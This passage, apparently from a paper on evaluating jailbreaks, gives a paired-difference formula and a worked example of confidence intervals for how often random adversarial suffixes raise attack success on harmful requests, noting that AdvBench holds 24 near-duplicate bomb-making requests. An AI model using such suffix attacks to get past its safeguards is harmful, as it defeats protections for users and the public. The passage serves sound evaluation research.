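$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-b_i), \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (a_i-b_i-D)^2}{n(n-1)}}.$$

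Suppose 20% of the requests succeed only with random suffixes and 10% succeed only without them. The success rate is then 10 points higher with random suffixes, and with 313 requests the 95% interval for that difference is about 4 to 16 points. With 50 requests, as in many of the studies above, the interval would be about −5 to 25 points, too wide to show whether random suffixes helped. Near-duplicate requests widen the interval further. In AdvBench, 24 requests are for bomb-making instructions, and an analysis should treat each group of such requests as a single observation.
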